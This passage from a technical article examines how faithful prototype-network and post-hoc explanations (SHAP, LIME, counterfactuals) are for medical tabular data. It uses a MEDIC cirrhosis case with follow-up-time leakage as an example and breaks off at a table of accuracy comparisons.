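The patient meets only a quarter of the conditions in the prototype that MEDIC ranks second, the lowest share for any of the 14 published parts. The patient meets the highest share, two of three conditions, in the shortest part, but MEDIC does not rank that part among the nearest five. It also leaves out a part that requires an enlarged liver, although the patient meets three of that part's five conditions.

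Counting conditions is a crude measure, since some may matter much more than others. But the explanation doesn't show which ones matter, so a doctor would have to do roughly the same thing.

Two of the patient's own values are also doubtful. R-universe, which hosts software and data for the R programming language, has the original trial records. In those records, patient 14 died after 1,217 days and has the same albumin, bilirubin and symptoms as the patient in MEDIC's table, but no cholesterol result. The 370 in MEDIC's table is therefore probably a column average that someone filled in when preparing the data. If so, one of the three mismatches with the second prototype is on a test with no recorded result.

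Patient 14 was also in treatment group 2, which the R Project's *Mayo Clinic Primary Biliary Cholangitis Data* lists as placebo. Karolczak and Stefanowski interpret a drug code of 1 as drug use. If their software numbered the two treatments alphabetically from zero, D-penicillamine would be 0 and placebo would be 1, and a doctor following their interpretation would mistake placebo for drug use.

### How a poor match can get a high score

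MEDIC measures distance between embeddings, which its encoder computes from the parts. Suppose an encoder produces a single number by adding 2 if the liver is not enlarged, 2 if bilirubin is between 0.79 and 3.43, and 0 if there are no spider-shaped vessels. A prototype that contains only the liver condition gets a 2, and so does a patient's part that contains only the bilirubin condition. The distance between them is zero even though they share no conditions. The condition on spider-shaped vessels would appear in explanations but never affect a distance, because it adds 0.

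The same thing can happen in MEDIC's more complicated encoder, because the training error has no term that keeps parts with different conditions apart. If two unrelated combinations of laboratory results both predict death, placing them close together can even make the prediction easier.

Pooling can make the prototypes shown differ more from what the network computes, because the patient's part closest to a prototype may cover different features. For example, a prototype about cholesterol and copper could match a part about clotting and triglycerides. The published case does not show which of the patient's parts MEDIC matched with each prototype, so a doctor can't tell which values the network compared.

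The case also omits the rule that turns distances into similarities. If the rule is exp(−*d*), the scores of 0.864 and 0.798 correspond to distances of 0.15 and 0.23. If it is 1/(1 + *d*), they correspond to 0.16 and 0.25. The order is the same either way, but a reader can't judge whether 0.864 is high without knowing how other patients score. If most patients score above 0.8 on this prototype, a score of 0.864 does little to distinguish this patient from the others.

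The missing class weights matter more. The fourth prototype requires a healthy albumin level, fast clotting and a long follow-up, which suggests a patient who survived. Its closeness to the current patient may have counted against the prediction of death, but the list presents it as part of the reason for that prediction.

Sorting prototypes by similarity can be as misleading here as it was for PIP-Net's fish crow, because MEDIC's final layer multiplies weights by distances. Suppose two prototypes both have a weight of −1 for death, and the patient is at distance 0.15 from the first and 3 from the second. The first lowers the score for death by 0.15 and the second by 3. A list of the nearest prototypes would include the first and probably leave out the second.

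A fairer comparison is with an average patient. If the average distances are 0.2 and 1, the first prototype raises this patient's score for death by 0.05 compared with the average. The second, which is missing from the list, lowers it by 2, an effect 40 times as large. MEDIC could list its prototypes by weight × (distance − average distance) without retraining.

### A column that reveals the outcome

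Four of the five nearest prototypes include the number of days since registration. The UCI Machine Learning Repository defines this as the time until death, a transplant or the end of the study, which nobody could know when making a prediction. Including such information in the input is called leakage.

In the original records, patient 12 died after 304 days of follow-up, while patient 13 was still alive at the last check, after 3,577 days. The trial enrolled patients until 1984 and its analysis took place in July 1986, so anyone still being followed then had at least about a year and a half of follow-up. A value of 304 days therefore strongly suggests that the patient died or had a transplant, and a long follow-up is evidence of survival.

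The follow-up column would be useless for a new patient, who has zero days of follow-up at registration. Every new patient would fall in the lowest bin, meeting this condition in two of MEDIC's parts and failing it in three others, regardless of their health. If short follow-up is associated with death in the training data, this would push every new patient's prediction towards death. Cross-validation can't reveal the problem, because the table also contains the test patients' final follow-up times. Any accuracy measured with this column is probably too high.

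In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that readable parts help people notice "unsound shortcut logic", such as a financial model that combines an applicant's ID number with a timestamp. The cirrhosis prototypes partly support this argument, since they show the leaking column's name and anyone who looks up its definition can see the problem. But the leak stayed in the model, and the MEDIC paper treats the column as a clinical indicator, at one point describing low values as "shorter hospital stays".

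A list of feature attributions could have shown the same column. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves say that feature importance is useful for detecting leaks. With either kind of explanation, someone has to know how each column was recorded to recognize a leak. A more reliable safeguard is to check before training whether each column's value would be known at the time of prediction. Survival models can still use the follow-up time because they treat it as part of the outcome.

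### The same gap in image networks

Researchers first documented the gap between latent and visible similarity in image networks, where it is easier to see. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte et al., 2020) describes a ProtoPNet prototype taken from a photograph of a spotted catbird. A person would probably look for something green, but the network gave a high similarity score to a patch of a different colour. Tests showed that it relied on texture, contrast and shape.

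Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the gap could be exploited. They took photographs in which ProtoPNet had matched a bird's head with a prototype of a head, and added noise too faint for people to notice. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype with the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. It still classified the images correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the change.

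In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files. The network learned to recognize those species by the traces of compression. When it was tested on uncompressed versions of the photographs, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to people. The prototypes still showed parts of birds, and nothing in the explanation indicated that the network was using compression.

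MEDIC groups laboratory values into bins, so most small changes leave the network's input the same. But a small change near a cut-off can move a value into another bin. The cirrhosis patient's bilirubin of 0.8 is only 0.01 above a cut-off, and a result of 0.7 would break a condition in four of the five nearest prototypes. A problem like the one in the JPEG experiment would be more worrying in medicine. If most of the deaths in a table come from one hospital, and that hospital's laboratory uses a different SGOT test, a network could learn to recognize the test, and its prototypes would show an SGOT range that looks like a sign of disease.

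Newer work has not eliminated the mismatch between the prototypes shown and what the network computes. Elhadri and colleagues list it among the open problems in their survey, and describe a skin-lesion network with a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. They also find no agreement on how to evaluate prototype explanations. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) provides software with 22 measures, 13 of them new.

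A test can also be too easy to pass. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) scores the correctness of prototypes by how often a model gives the same prediction for an input and its prototype. A prototype could pass this test while sharing almost no visible features with the input. The test also doesn't fit MEDIC very well, because a part with three conditions lacks values for the other features, which the model needs to make a classification.

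### When the listed prototypes guarantee the prediction

A short list of prototypes might not be enough to justify a prediction, even if every similarity score made sense to a doctor. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation sufficient if every input that fits it gets the same prediction. The paper illustrates the problem with an invented network that distinguishes two kinds of penguin.

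| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Emperor scores 47 and royal scores 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If the explanation lists only the closest prototype, it shows a royal beak with a similarity of 8, which implies that all the other similarities are at most 8. But a second image could have similarities of 6 and 7 for the two emperor prototypes and the same values as the first image for the rest. Its explanation would be identical, but the network would predict an emperor penguin, with a score of 137 against 115 for royal.

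Adding the second-closest prototype, the neck patch with a similarity of 3, is enough to guarantee the prediction in this example. The three unlisted similarities can now be at most 3. In the worst case for the prediction, the emperor beak and the black back both reach 3 and the royal crests fall to 0. Royal still scores 95 against 81.

Real networks need far longer lists of prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven image datasets and added prototypes to each explanation in order of similarity until the prediction was certain. On six of the seven, the average explanation needed more than ten prototypes. The average was 239 on bird photographs, where the network started with about 2,000, and 897 out of about 1,000 on a dataset of 100 kinds of object. Incorrect predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones (352 against 217 for the birds), so a long list may be a sign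 that the model is unsure.

The number of prototypes needed depends heavily on the network's design. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other kinds of prototype network. On the bird photographs, PIP-Net needed an average of 18 prototypes and ProtoPNet needed 314. PIP-Net's weights are never negative and most of them are zero, so few prototypes can affect any one class. Its accuracy was slightly lower than ProtoPNet's, at 82.7% compared with 83.9%.

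These guarantees connect the similarities to the prediction, but not to what a person sees in the image. Soria, Chihani and colleagues added names such as "royal beak" to make their example easier to follow, but a real network might respond to something else in that part of the image.

MEDIC's hard bins make a stronger check possible. The cirrhosis patient has ten numeric features with three bins each, four categorical features with two values each, and one with three, so the model can receive at most 3¹⁰ × 2⁴ × 3 = 2,834,352 different inputs. A computer could run the model on all of them and find the smallest set of the patient's values that guarantees a prediction of death, whatever the other values are. The doctor could read the result as laboratory ranges, without having to interpret a latent space.

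This approach stops working as the number of features grows. Thirty numeric features with three bins each have about 206 trillion combinations. The check would also include combinations that no real patient has, so it might list more conditions than necessary.

### What could close the gap, and at what cost

The most direct remedy is to measure distance in the original features, as GMLVQ does. With MEDIC's components, the similarity could be the weighted share of a prototype's conditions that the patient meets. With equal weights, the first cirrhosis prototype would score 4/7, or 0.57, and the second would score 0.25. A doctor could check these numbers by hand. Such a score is less flexible, though, because it can't account for two abnormalities that matter only in combination unless the combination has its own condition.

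Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend the opposite approach, computing similarity from the network's internal embeddings, because raw distances lose contrast in tables with many columns. Two patients are then close when the model treats them alike. This distance describes the model accurately, but if the model treats two very different patients alike, showing a doctor one as "similar" to the other is misleading unless the doctor also learns why the model groups them together.

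Listing the conditions that a patient does and does not meet, as in the table above, takes almost no effort and requires no retraining. It would have shown the mismatch on the liver immediately. But it doesn't fix the mismatch, and a doctor who sees a similarity of 0.846 beside one match out of four can only conclude that the explanation is unreliable.

MEDIC could also restrict each prototype to the mask that produced it, so that a prototype about cholesterol and copper is compared only with the patient's cholesterol and copper. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does something similar for images. Its network compares each part of an object with a prototype for that part, and the final score is the exact sum of terms that each depend only on the patches credited to them.

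This restriction should suit tables well because a feature such as albumin is always in the same column, whereas ProtoPNet has to search a whole photograph for a bird's head. MEDIC would need retraining with it, and the effect on accuracy is unknown. The encoder could still give similar embeddings to different values of the same features, such as high and low cholesterol.

Perturbation tests can reveal whether it does. Nauta and colleagues changed one property of an image at a time, such as its colour or texture, and recorded

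importance = (similarity before the change) − (similarity after the change).

They kept the patch's location fixed so that the network couldn't match the prototype with another part of the changed image. For MEDIC, one would move a single feature to another bin and keep the same mask. If changing the patient's liver from enlarged to normal didn't change the similarity to any of the five prototypes, the liver condition would be irrelevant to those matches, even though it appears in all of them.

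Testing each feature of the cirrhosis patient would take only 26 changes, two for each numeric feature and six in total for the categorical features. But single changes can miss features that matter only together, and testing every pair would take another 314 changes. Some of the changed records would describe implausible patients, and the perturbation test would itself be a post-hoc explanation.

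Another option is to make the network less sensitive to small changes. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on deliberately altered images, which made its explanations more robust but lowered its accuracy.

All of these tests compare an explanation with the model. To test whether the model has found the right pattern, researchers need data with a known pattern. Karolczak and Stefanowski report that the field has no tabular datasets with well-defined true concepts, and call for synthetic ones. Jiang and colleagues' artificial data for ProtoGate partly meet this need, but they scored only which features the model selected. That score would not fully test a MEDIC part, which also specifies a range of values for each feature.

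Researchers could test MEDIC on 1,000 artificial patients who die whenever bilirubin is above 3.4 and albumin is below 3.5, with 20 irrelevant laboratory tests added to the data. They would check whether MEDIC learns a part with those two conditions, whether its cut-offs are close to the true ones, and whether that part has the largest effect on the predictions. A model that fails on such simple data is unlikely to do better on real patients. Passing would be weaker evidence of how it performs on them, because real diseases rarely follow a rule with two conditions.

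## How black-box predictions are explained after the fact

A hospital that already has an accurate black-box model can keep it and explain its predictions with a post-hoc tool. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Other tools look for a change in the patient's data that would alter the prediction, approximate the model with a simpler one, or show the doctor similar patients.

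### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP gives each of the patient's features a share of the difference between the prediction for that patient and the model's average prediction. It calculates the shares with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% when given neither of two features, 30% when given only feature A, 20% when given only B, and 70% when given both. A's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after B.

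| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| B, then A | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so A receives 35 points and B receives 25. Together they account for the full 60 points between 10% and 70%. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

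where *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in the set *S*, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, it is always ½.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The contributions add up to the total, features with the same effect get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero. If one model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution in that model is the sum of its contributions in the other two.

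The result hides interactions between features. In the example, A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 10, while the other 30 appear only when the model has both. Another model, with no interaction, might predict 45% with A alone and 35% with B alone, and A and B would again receive 35 and 25 points. The two explanations are identical, but if B turns out to be a laboratory error, removing it lowers the predicted risk to 30% in the first model and only to 45% in the second.

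Calculating exact SHAP values requires a prediction for every possible set of features, which means 32,768 sets for the 15 features in the cirrhosis table and more than a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, therefore tests only a sample of the sets when there are many features. TreeExplainer calculates exact values much faster by using the structure of decision trees. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, timed both tools on data from 50 people. TreeExplainer took less than 0.4 seconds for each of three tree-based models, while KernelSHAP took 102 seconds for a support vector machine, another kind of black box.

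### What it means for a laboratory value to be "not known"

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP has to fill in the ones it treats as unknown. There are two main ways to do this:

- marginal: *v*(*S*) = the average of *f*(*x*_S, *z*_rest) over a background set of patients *z*
- conditional: *v*(*S*) = the expected value of *f*(*X*), given that *X*_S = *x*_S

Marginal filling-in keeps the patient's known values and copies the rest from other patients, even if the combination is unrealistic. Conditional filling-in uses only values that are realistic for someone with the known results. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. Laboratory values are rarely independent, so the two methods will usually disagree on them.

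Suppose a model's risk score is simply a patient's standardized AST, and the model ignores ALT, another liver enzyme. The two enzymes follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. For a patient who is 2 standard deviations above average on both, the score is 2, and SHAP divides it as follows:

| Filling-in | AST | ALT |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The conditional version gives ALT credit because a high ALT suggests a high AST. Knowing only ALT raises the expected score from 0 to 1.8, and ALT receives half of that.

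Marginal and conditional SHAP values are both correct, but they answer different questions. According to *DynSHAP* (2026), marginal SHAP is based on what the model would predict if someone intervened on a feature, while conditional SHAP is based on what it would predict for a realistic case with that feature value. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a patient's sex needs the marginal version. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that the marginal version always gives zero to a feature the model does not use, while the conditional version may not.

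Marginal filling-in can create impossible patients. Direct bilirubin is one part of total bilirubin, but marginal SHAP might combine one patient's total of 0.8 with another's direct bilirubin of 3.0. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's prediction could be almost anything, and it still enters the average. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal Shapley values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

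Conditional filling-in avoids creating impossible patients but requires knowing how all the features vary together. This is usually unknown and has to be estimated (*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). With a few hundred patients and 15 features, the estimate may be poor. A SHAP chart is therefore hard to interpret unless its makers report which filling-in method they used and which patients supplied the background values.

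### How LIME fits a line around one patient

LIME describes how a black box behaves near one patient.

1. It creates artificial patients by randomly changing the patient's values.
2. It runs the black box on each of them.
3. It gives more weight to artificial patients who are closer to the real one.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the black box's predictions. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

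In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimizes

Σ π(*x*′) (*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′))² + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the black box, π(*x*′) is the closeness weight of an artificial patient *x*′, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as close. Suppose a black box gives a risk of 10% below a cut-off for one standardized laboratory value and 70% above it, and the patient is 1 unit below the cut-off. If the weighted artificial patients form a bell curve around the real one, the slope of the best line depends on the width of that curve:

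| Standard deviation of the neighbourhood | Slope (percentage points per unit) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 5.8 |

The laboratory value seems irrelevant with the narrowest setting and very important with the middle one, even though each of the three lines is the best fit for its neighbourhood. Tree-based models change their predictions in jumps like this one, so the problem matters in practice for medical tables.

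LIME explains a simple linear model that may not behave like the original model, so *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) recommends checking how well the linear model fits. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in US census data. The typical linear model captured about 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's predictions for nearby data points, and a fifth of the linear models captured less than half.

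LIME's weights don't add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, so a reader can't check whether they account for the whole difference. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes LIME as unstable for patients in sparse regions of the data or near a decision boundary. Doctors often want explanations most for these patients.

Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, argue that rare diseases cause a further problem, because the black box predicts almost no risk for most of the artificial patients. They trained models to predict lung cancer from UK primary-care records. One training set had equal numbers of patients with and without cancer, and another had 82 cancers among 13,460 patients. For one person with lung cancer, LIME's weight for age was 0.15 with the first model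 and 0.01 with the second. Across 100 patients, fewer than 10% of the features in LIME's top-ten lists held the same position for both models, and the same was true of SHAP.

The two models made different predictions, so their explanations should differ too. This makes the finding weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than it seems. It is more useful as a warning to developers that balancing their data before training can change which features appear to matter.

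### Counterfactuals and surrogate trees

A counterfactual can explain a prediction by showing a change to the patient's record that would lead to a different one. Counterfactuals can also explain refusals to classify. They work with any model, and a user can test them by entering the changed values.

Alalawi's hepatitis C study shows how hard counterfactual explanations can be to interpret. The data cover 615 people, of whom 540 were blood donors without diagnosed liver disease and 30 had cirrhosis. For one patient with predicted cirrhosis, raising albumin by 2.5 standard deviations and bilirubin by 2.2 changed the prediction to "donor". Higher albumin would be a good sign, but higher bilirubin usually means that the liver is clearing waste less well. The counterfactual describes the model correctly but would make no sense as a treatment goal.

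That counterfactual was also only one of many possible ones. In a separate run for the same patient, the software found four others, none of which noticeably changed albumin or bilirubin. Two of them changed only ALT, cholesterol, creatinine or total protein and left all six plotted laboratory values unchanged.

Counterfactuals can be implausible, such as Karolczak and Stefanowski's example of a ten-year-old with a PhD. A counterfactual also tends to lie just across the decision boundary, where another small change could reverse the prediction again. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest that a prototype would be a safer target because it represents a typical member of the other class.

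A surrogate tree explains the whole model instead of one prediction. Researchers train a small decision tree to reproduce the black box's outputs, then read the tree's rules. The tree's fidelity is how often it agrees with the black box. If they agree for 950 of 1,000 patients, the tree's rules don't explain the black box's outputs for the other 50, who may include many of the unusual cases. A deeper tree would agree more often but be harder to read.

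### Similar patients chosen after training

Prototypes chosen after training offer the familiar format of a similar case without any change to the model.

MMD-Critic selects its representative patients by minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two groups differ:

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*p*, *p*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *p*),

where *k* is a similarity score, *x* and *x*′ are patients in the table, and *p* and *p*′ are prototypes. The last term favours prototypes that resemble many patients, and the middle term discourages prototypes that resemble each other.

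When MMD-Critic selects prototypes using the original features, it does not use the black box's predictions. It therefore selects the same prototypes for two models trained on the same table, even if the models disagree about every patient. The prototypes summarize the data well but provide no evidence of how either model works.

A-PETE, designed for tree ensembles such as random forests, uses the model itself to measure similarity. Each tree sorts patients into end groups called leaves, and two patients are similar if they often land in the same leaf. A-PETE uses this kind of similarity to pick central patients and automatically sets how many to keep.

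In a random forest that averages its trees' probabilities, this distance limits how much two patients' predicted risks can differ. If two patients share a leaf in 80 of 100 trees, those 80 trees give them the same risk. Only the other 20 can differ, so the two predictions are at most 20 percentage points apart. This limit doesn't apply to XGBoost, because its trees' outputs can be any size.

Even so, the displayed patient did not help produce the prediction the way a built-in prototype does. The two patients may also look quite different to a doctor, since the trees may not have used many of their features. The displayed patient may also have had a different outcome from the one the model predicts, so a doctor should see both the model's prediction for that patient and the actual outcome.

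Bektaş and Gönen mention a similar option for neural networks, looking for representative patients in the network's latent space after training. This reflects how the network groups patients, but as with MEDIC, patients who are close in latent space may not look similar.

### When explanations disagree

SHAP and LIME can rank features in opposite orders even when both are right, because SHAP measures how far each feature moves a patient's score from the average, while LIME estimates how sensitive the score is to each feature near that patient. Suppose a model's score is 3 × albumin + 1 × creatinine, with both values standardized, and a patient has average albumin and a creatinine 2 standard deviations above average. SHAP attributes 0 to albumin and 2 to creatinine, so it ranks creatinine first. LIME, if run without binning the features, gives them weights of about 3 and 1, so it ranks albumin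 first.

| Feature | Marginal SHAP value | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 3 × 0 = 0 | 3 |
| Creatinine | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 |

SHAP and LIME can highlight different features for the same patient because they measure different things. For example, SHAP may attribute a patient's above-average score to creatinine, while LIME may show that a change in albumin would affect the score more than a change in creatinine. These results are compatible, but a doctor who reads both as lists of "the most important features" would think they contradict each other.

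Agreement between explanation methods varies widely across studies. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy drops when one feature is shuffled. The highest rank correlation between any two of these methods was 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which used recordings of eye movements, found correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 between SHAP and LIME for three tree ensembles.

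Alalawi compared the top five features from SHAP and LIME in 20 combinations of model and disease stage. The two lists shared between one and four features, with an average of 3.35. Two random lists of five from the 12 features would share about 2.1, so the agreement was better than chance but far from complete. The SHAP lists covered 50 people, while each LIME list covered only one, which probably explains some of the difference.

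In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they had encountered such conflicts between explanations in their daily work.

SHAP can also give different explanations for the same prediction when it is run more than once. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times, drawing a new background set of 100 people each time. For a neural network trained on a table of 392 diabetes records, the top three features differed between two runs by more than the researchers' threshold in 30% of comparisons. They based this threshold on randomly perturbed rankings. The usual top feature ranked first about 96% of the time, so the instability mostly affected the lower ranks. On a larger table of loan applicants, the usual top feature ranked first only 70% of the time.

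On the smaller tables, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. Replacing the background sample with a few cluster averages made the runs agree more, but on the loan data the top three features often differed from those found with the full background. Explanations can therefore be stable across runs and still depend on a questionable choice of background data.

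### How encoding changes an explanation

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed that grouping ages into ranges can change SHAP's ranking of features. They trained XGBoost to predict income from US census records. For one person, age was the most important feature, but it fell to fifth place when they divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, without changing the model. In separate tests, where they retrained the model on the grouped ages, age's rank changed by up to 20 places for some people.

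Patel's experiment suggests that such large changes in rank are unusual. Across six ways of grouping ages, the median rank correlation with the original explanation never fell below 0.979, and the typical person's top three features stayed the same. But with the random forest fixed, dividing age into three equal ranges changed age's SHAP value by 59 times as much as rerunning SHAP did. A reader who compares the sizes of the contributions could therefore reach a different conclusion, even though the top few features would usually look the same.

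Patel also proved that KernelSHAP gives the same values in this setting as it would for a person whose age really was the replacement value, compared with a background grouped the same way, so SHAP correctly explained a slightly different input. Prediction accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the problem.

Both experiments used census data, but laboratory values are just as easy to group. If a model uses an exact albumin of 2.27 and the explanation uses only "low", SHAP explains a different input from the one the model used. MEDIC's explanations also depend on bins, but its predictions use the same bins, so this mismatch can't occur. Someone who wants to hide how a model works can also manipulate post-hoc explanations.

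### What attributions cannot show

Some of SHAP's limits would remain even with unlimited computing time. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

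The proof concerns a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the model would respond to a small change in one feature. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, the user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. The proof also requires that the feature can vary around the patient's value and that some background patients lie outside that range.

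An attribution measured from a model's average prediction does not show whether the risk rises or falls as a feature increases. Suppose two models use potassium as their only feature, and both predict a 30% risk for a patient with a potassium of 5.0 and a 10% risk on average. Both attribute 20 percentage points to potassium, even though the risk could be rising at 5.0 in one model and falling in the other.

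A positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the risk, and a value of zero does not mean that changing the feature would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival results.

The theorem doesn't apply to every model. In a linear model, for example, most attribution methods do identify each feature's effect. A simple alternative to attribution is to rerun the model with different values, such as potassium levels of 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5, and see directly whether the predicted risk rises or falls.

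Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning without ties. If AST and ALT carry the same information, one training run may rely mainly on AST and the next mainly on ALT. A faithful ranking would change between the two runs, so a stable one has to be wrong about one of the models or rank the two features equally.

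Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. This better shows what the data support, but a hospital usually runs a single model, which the average may not describe. Prototype models face a similar problem when different training runs produce different prototypes.

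### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on ProtoPNet, made the best-known case against relying on post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019).

1. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box.
2. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
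3. Users usually can't tell which inputs those are. If an explanation is right for 90% of patients, a doctor doesn't know whether the current patient is among the other 10%.
4. On structured data with meaningful features, interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes.
5. For high-stakes decisions, developers should therefore use an interpretable model unless they can show that none performs well enough.

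The second step applies well to surrogate trees and LIME, because both replace the black box with a simpler model that makes its own predictions. It applies less well to SHAP, because SHAP values aren't meant to predict what the model will do for other patients. A SHAP value is the exact answer to a defined question, provided that the software considers every set of features and the user accepts its way of filling in unknown values. It leaves out interactions between features, but that doesn't make it wrong, just as an average blood pressure isn't wrong for leaving out most of a day's readings.

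This reply shows that SHAP can be correct, but not that it gives doctors the information they want. The results of Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't, because people tend to read attributions as predictions of what would happen if a value changed. Rudin's conclusion could therefore still hold with a weaker second step, that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out and users may not know what.

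Supporters of post-hoc tools also point out that they work with any model. This helps when a hospital has bought a system it cannot redesign, or when a researcher wants to compare several models in the same way. Alalawi accepts interpretable models as the theoretical ideal but considers SHAP and LIME the most practical way to examine accurate tree ensembles. This argument is stronger the more accuracy an interpretable model would lose. The next section examines that loss for prototype networks.

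Others argue that testing matters more than explanation. They point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Bektaş and Gönen favour interpretable models but agree that validation is essential, ideally on data from outside the original hospital.

The leaked follow-up time in MEDIC's cirrhosis data supports this emphasis on testing. It stayed in the model despite the readable prototypes, but a test on newly registered patients would probably have exposed it through poor predictions. However, testing may not show why a model fails, and it can't cover every future change in patients or laboratory methods. Faithful explanations can help with both problems.

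### The two approaches side by side

The table compares the post-hoc tools with two built-in prototype models, GMLVQ and MEDIC.

| Method | What it explains | What is exact | What is approximate | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Why a prediction differs from the average | The total, and each share in a full calculation | Sampled sets and estimated distributions | Whether the shares add up and stay the same in a second run |
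| LIME | How the prediction changes near one patient | The simple model's own weights | The simple model's match to the black box | The fit, and the effect of a different neighbourhood |
| Counterfactual | One change that alters the prediction | The new prediction | Whether the change is the smallest or medically plausible | The prediction for the changed record |
| Surrogate tree | The model's general pattern | The tree's own rules | Their match to the black box | How often the two agree |
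| Prototypes chosen afterwards | Which patients are typical or similar | The records shown | Their connection to the prediction | The model's prediction for each one |
| GMLVQ | Which prototype is nearest | The distances and the predicted class | Each feature's share, if the model weights pairs of features | All the arithmetic |
| MEDIC | Which stored parts are closest | The distances and class weights inside the network | The match between those distances and the visible conditions | Which conditions the patient meets |

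GMLVQ lets the user check the most. MEDIC is more like the post-hoc tools than its design suggests, because a doctor can't recalculate its distances from the conditions shown on the screen.

The approaches can also work together. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend starting with prototypes and turning to feature-level tools when a case needs a closer look. SHAP could explain MEDIC's similarity score instead of its final prediction. For the cirrhosis patient, it would subtract the average patient's similarity to the closest prototype from this patient's similarity, then divide the difference among the 15 features. This would show whether the mismatch on the enlarged liver lowered the similarity. The calculation could be exact, but someone would still have to decide how to fill in the values that each set of features leaves out.

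## How prototype networks compare in accuracy on medical datasets

Rudin's case for interpretable models depends on how much accuracy they lose. MEDIC, ProtoNAM and ProtoGate all scored about as well as black-box models in tests by their designers. But these tests used different datasets and measures, and none included the most accurate models now available.

### MEDIC on three small tables

Karolczak and Stefanowski compared MEDIC with four other models on three public tables. The scores are g-means, so 1 is perfect.

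| Model | Cirrhosis (312 patients) | Kidney disease (158) | Diabetes (768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.6564 | 0.9889 | 0.7327 |
| Random forest | 0.6742 | 1.0000 | 0.7432 |
| XGBoost | 0.6840 | 0.9889 | 0.7453 |
| Plain neural network | 0.6765 | 1.0000 | 0.7381 |
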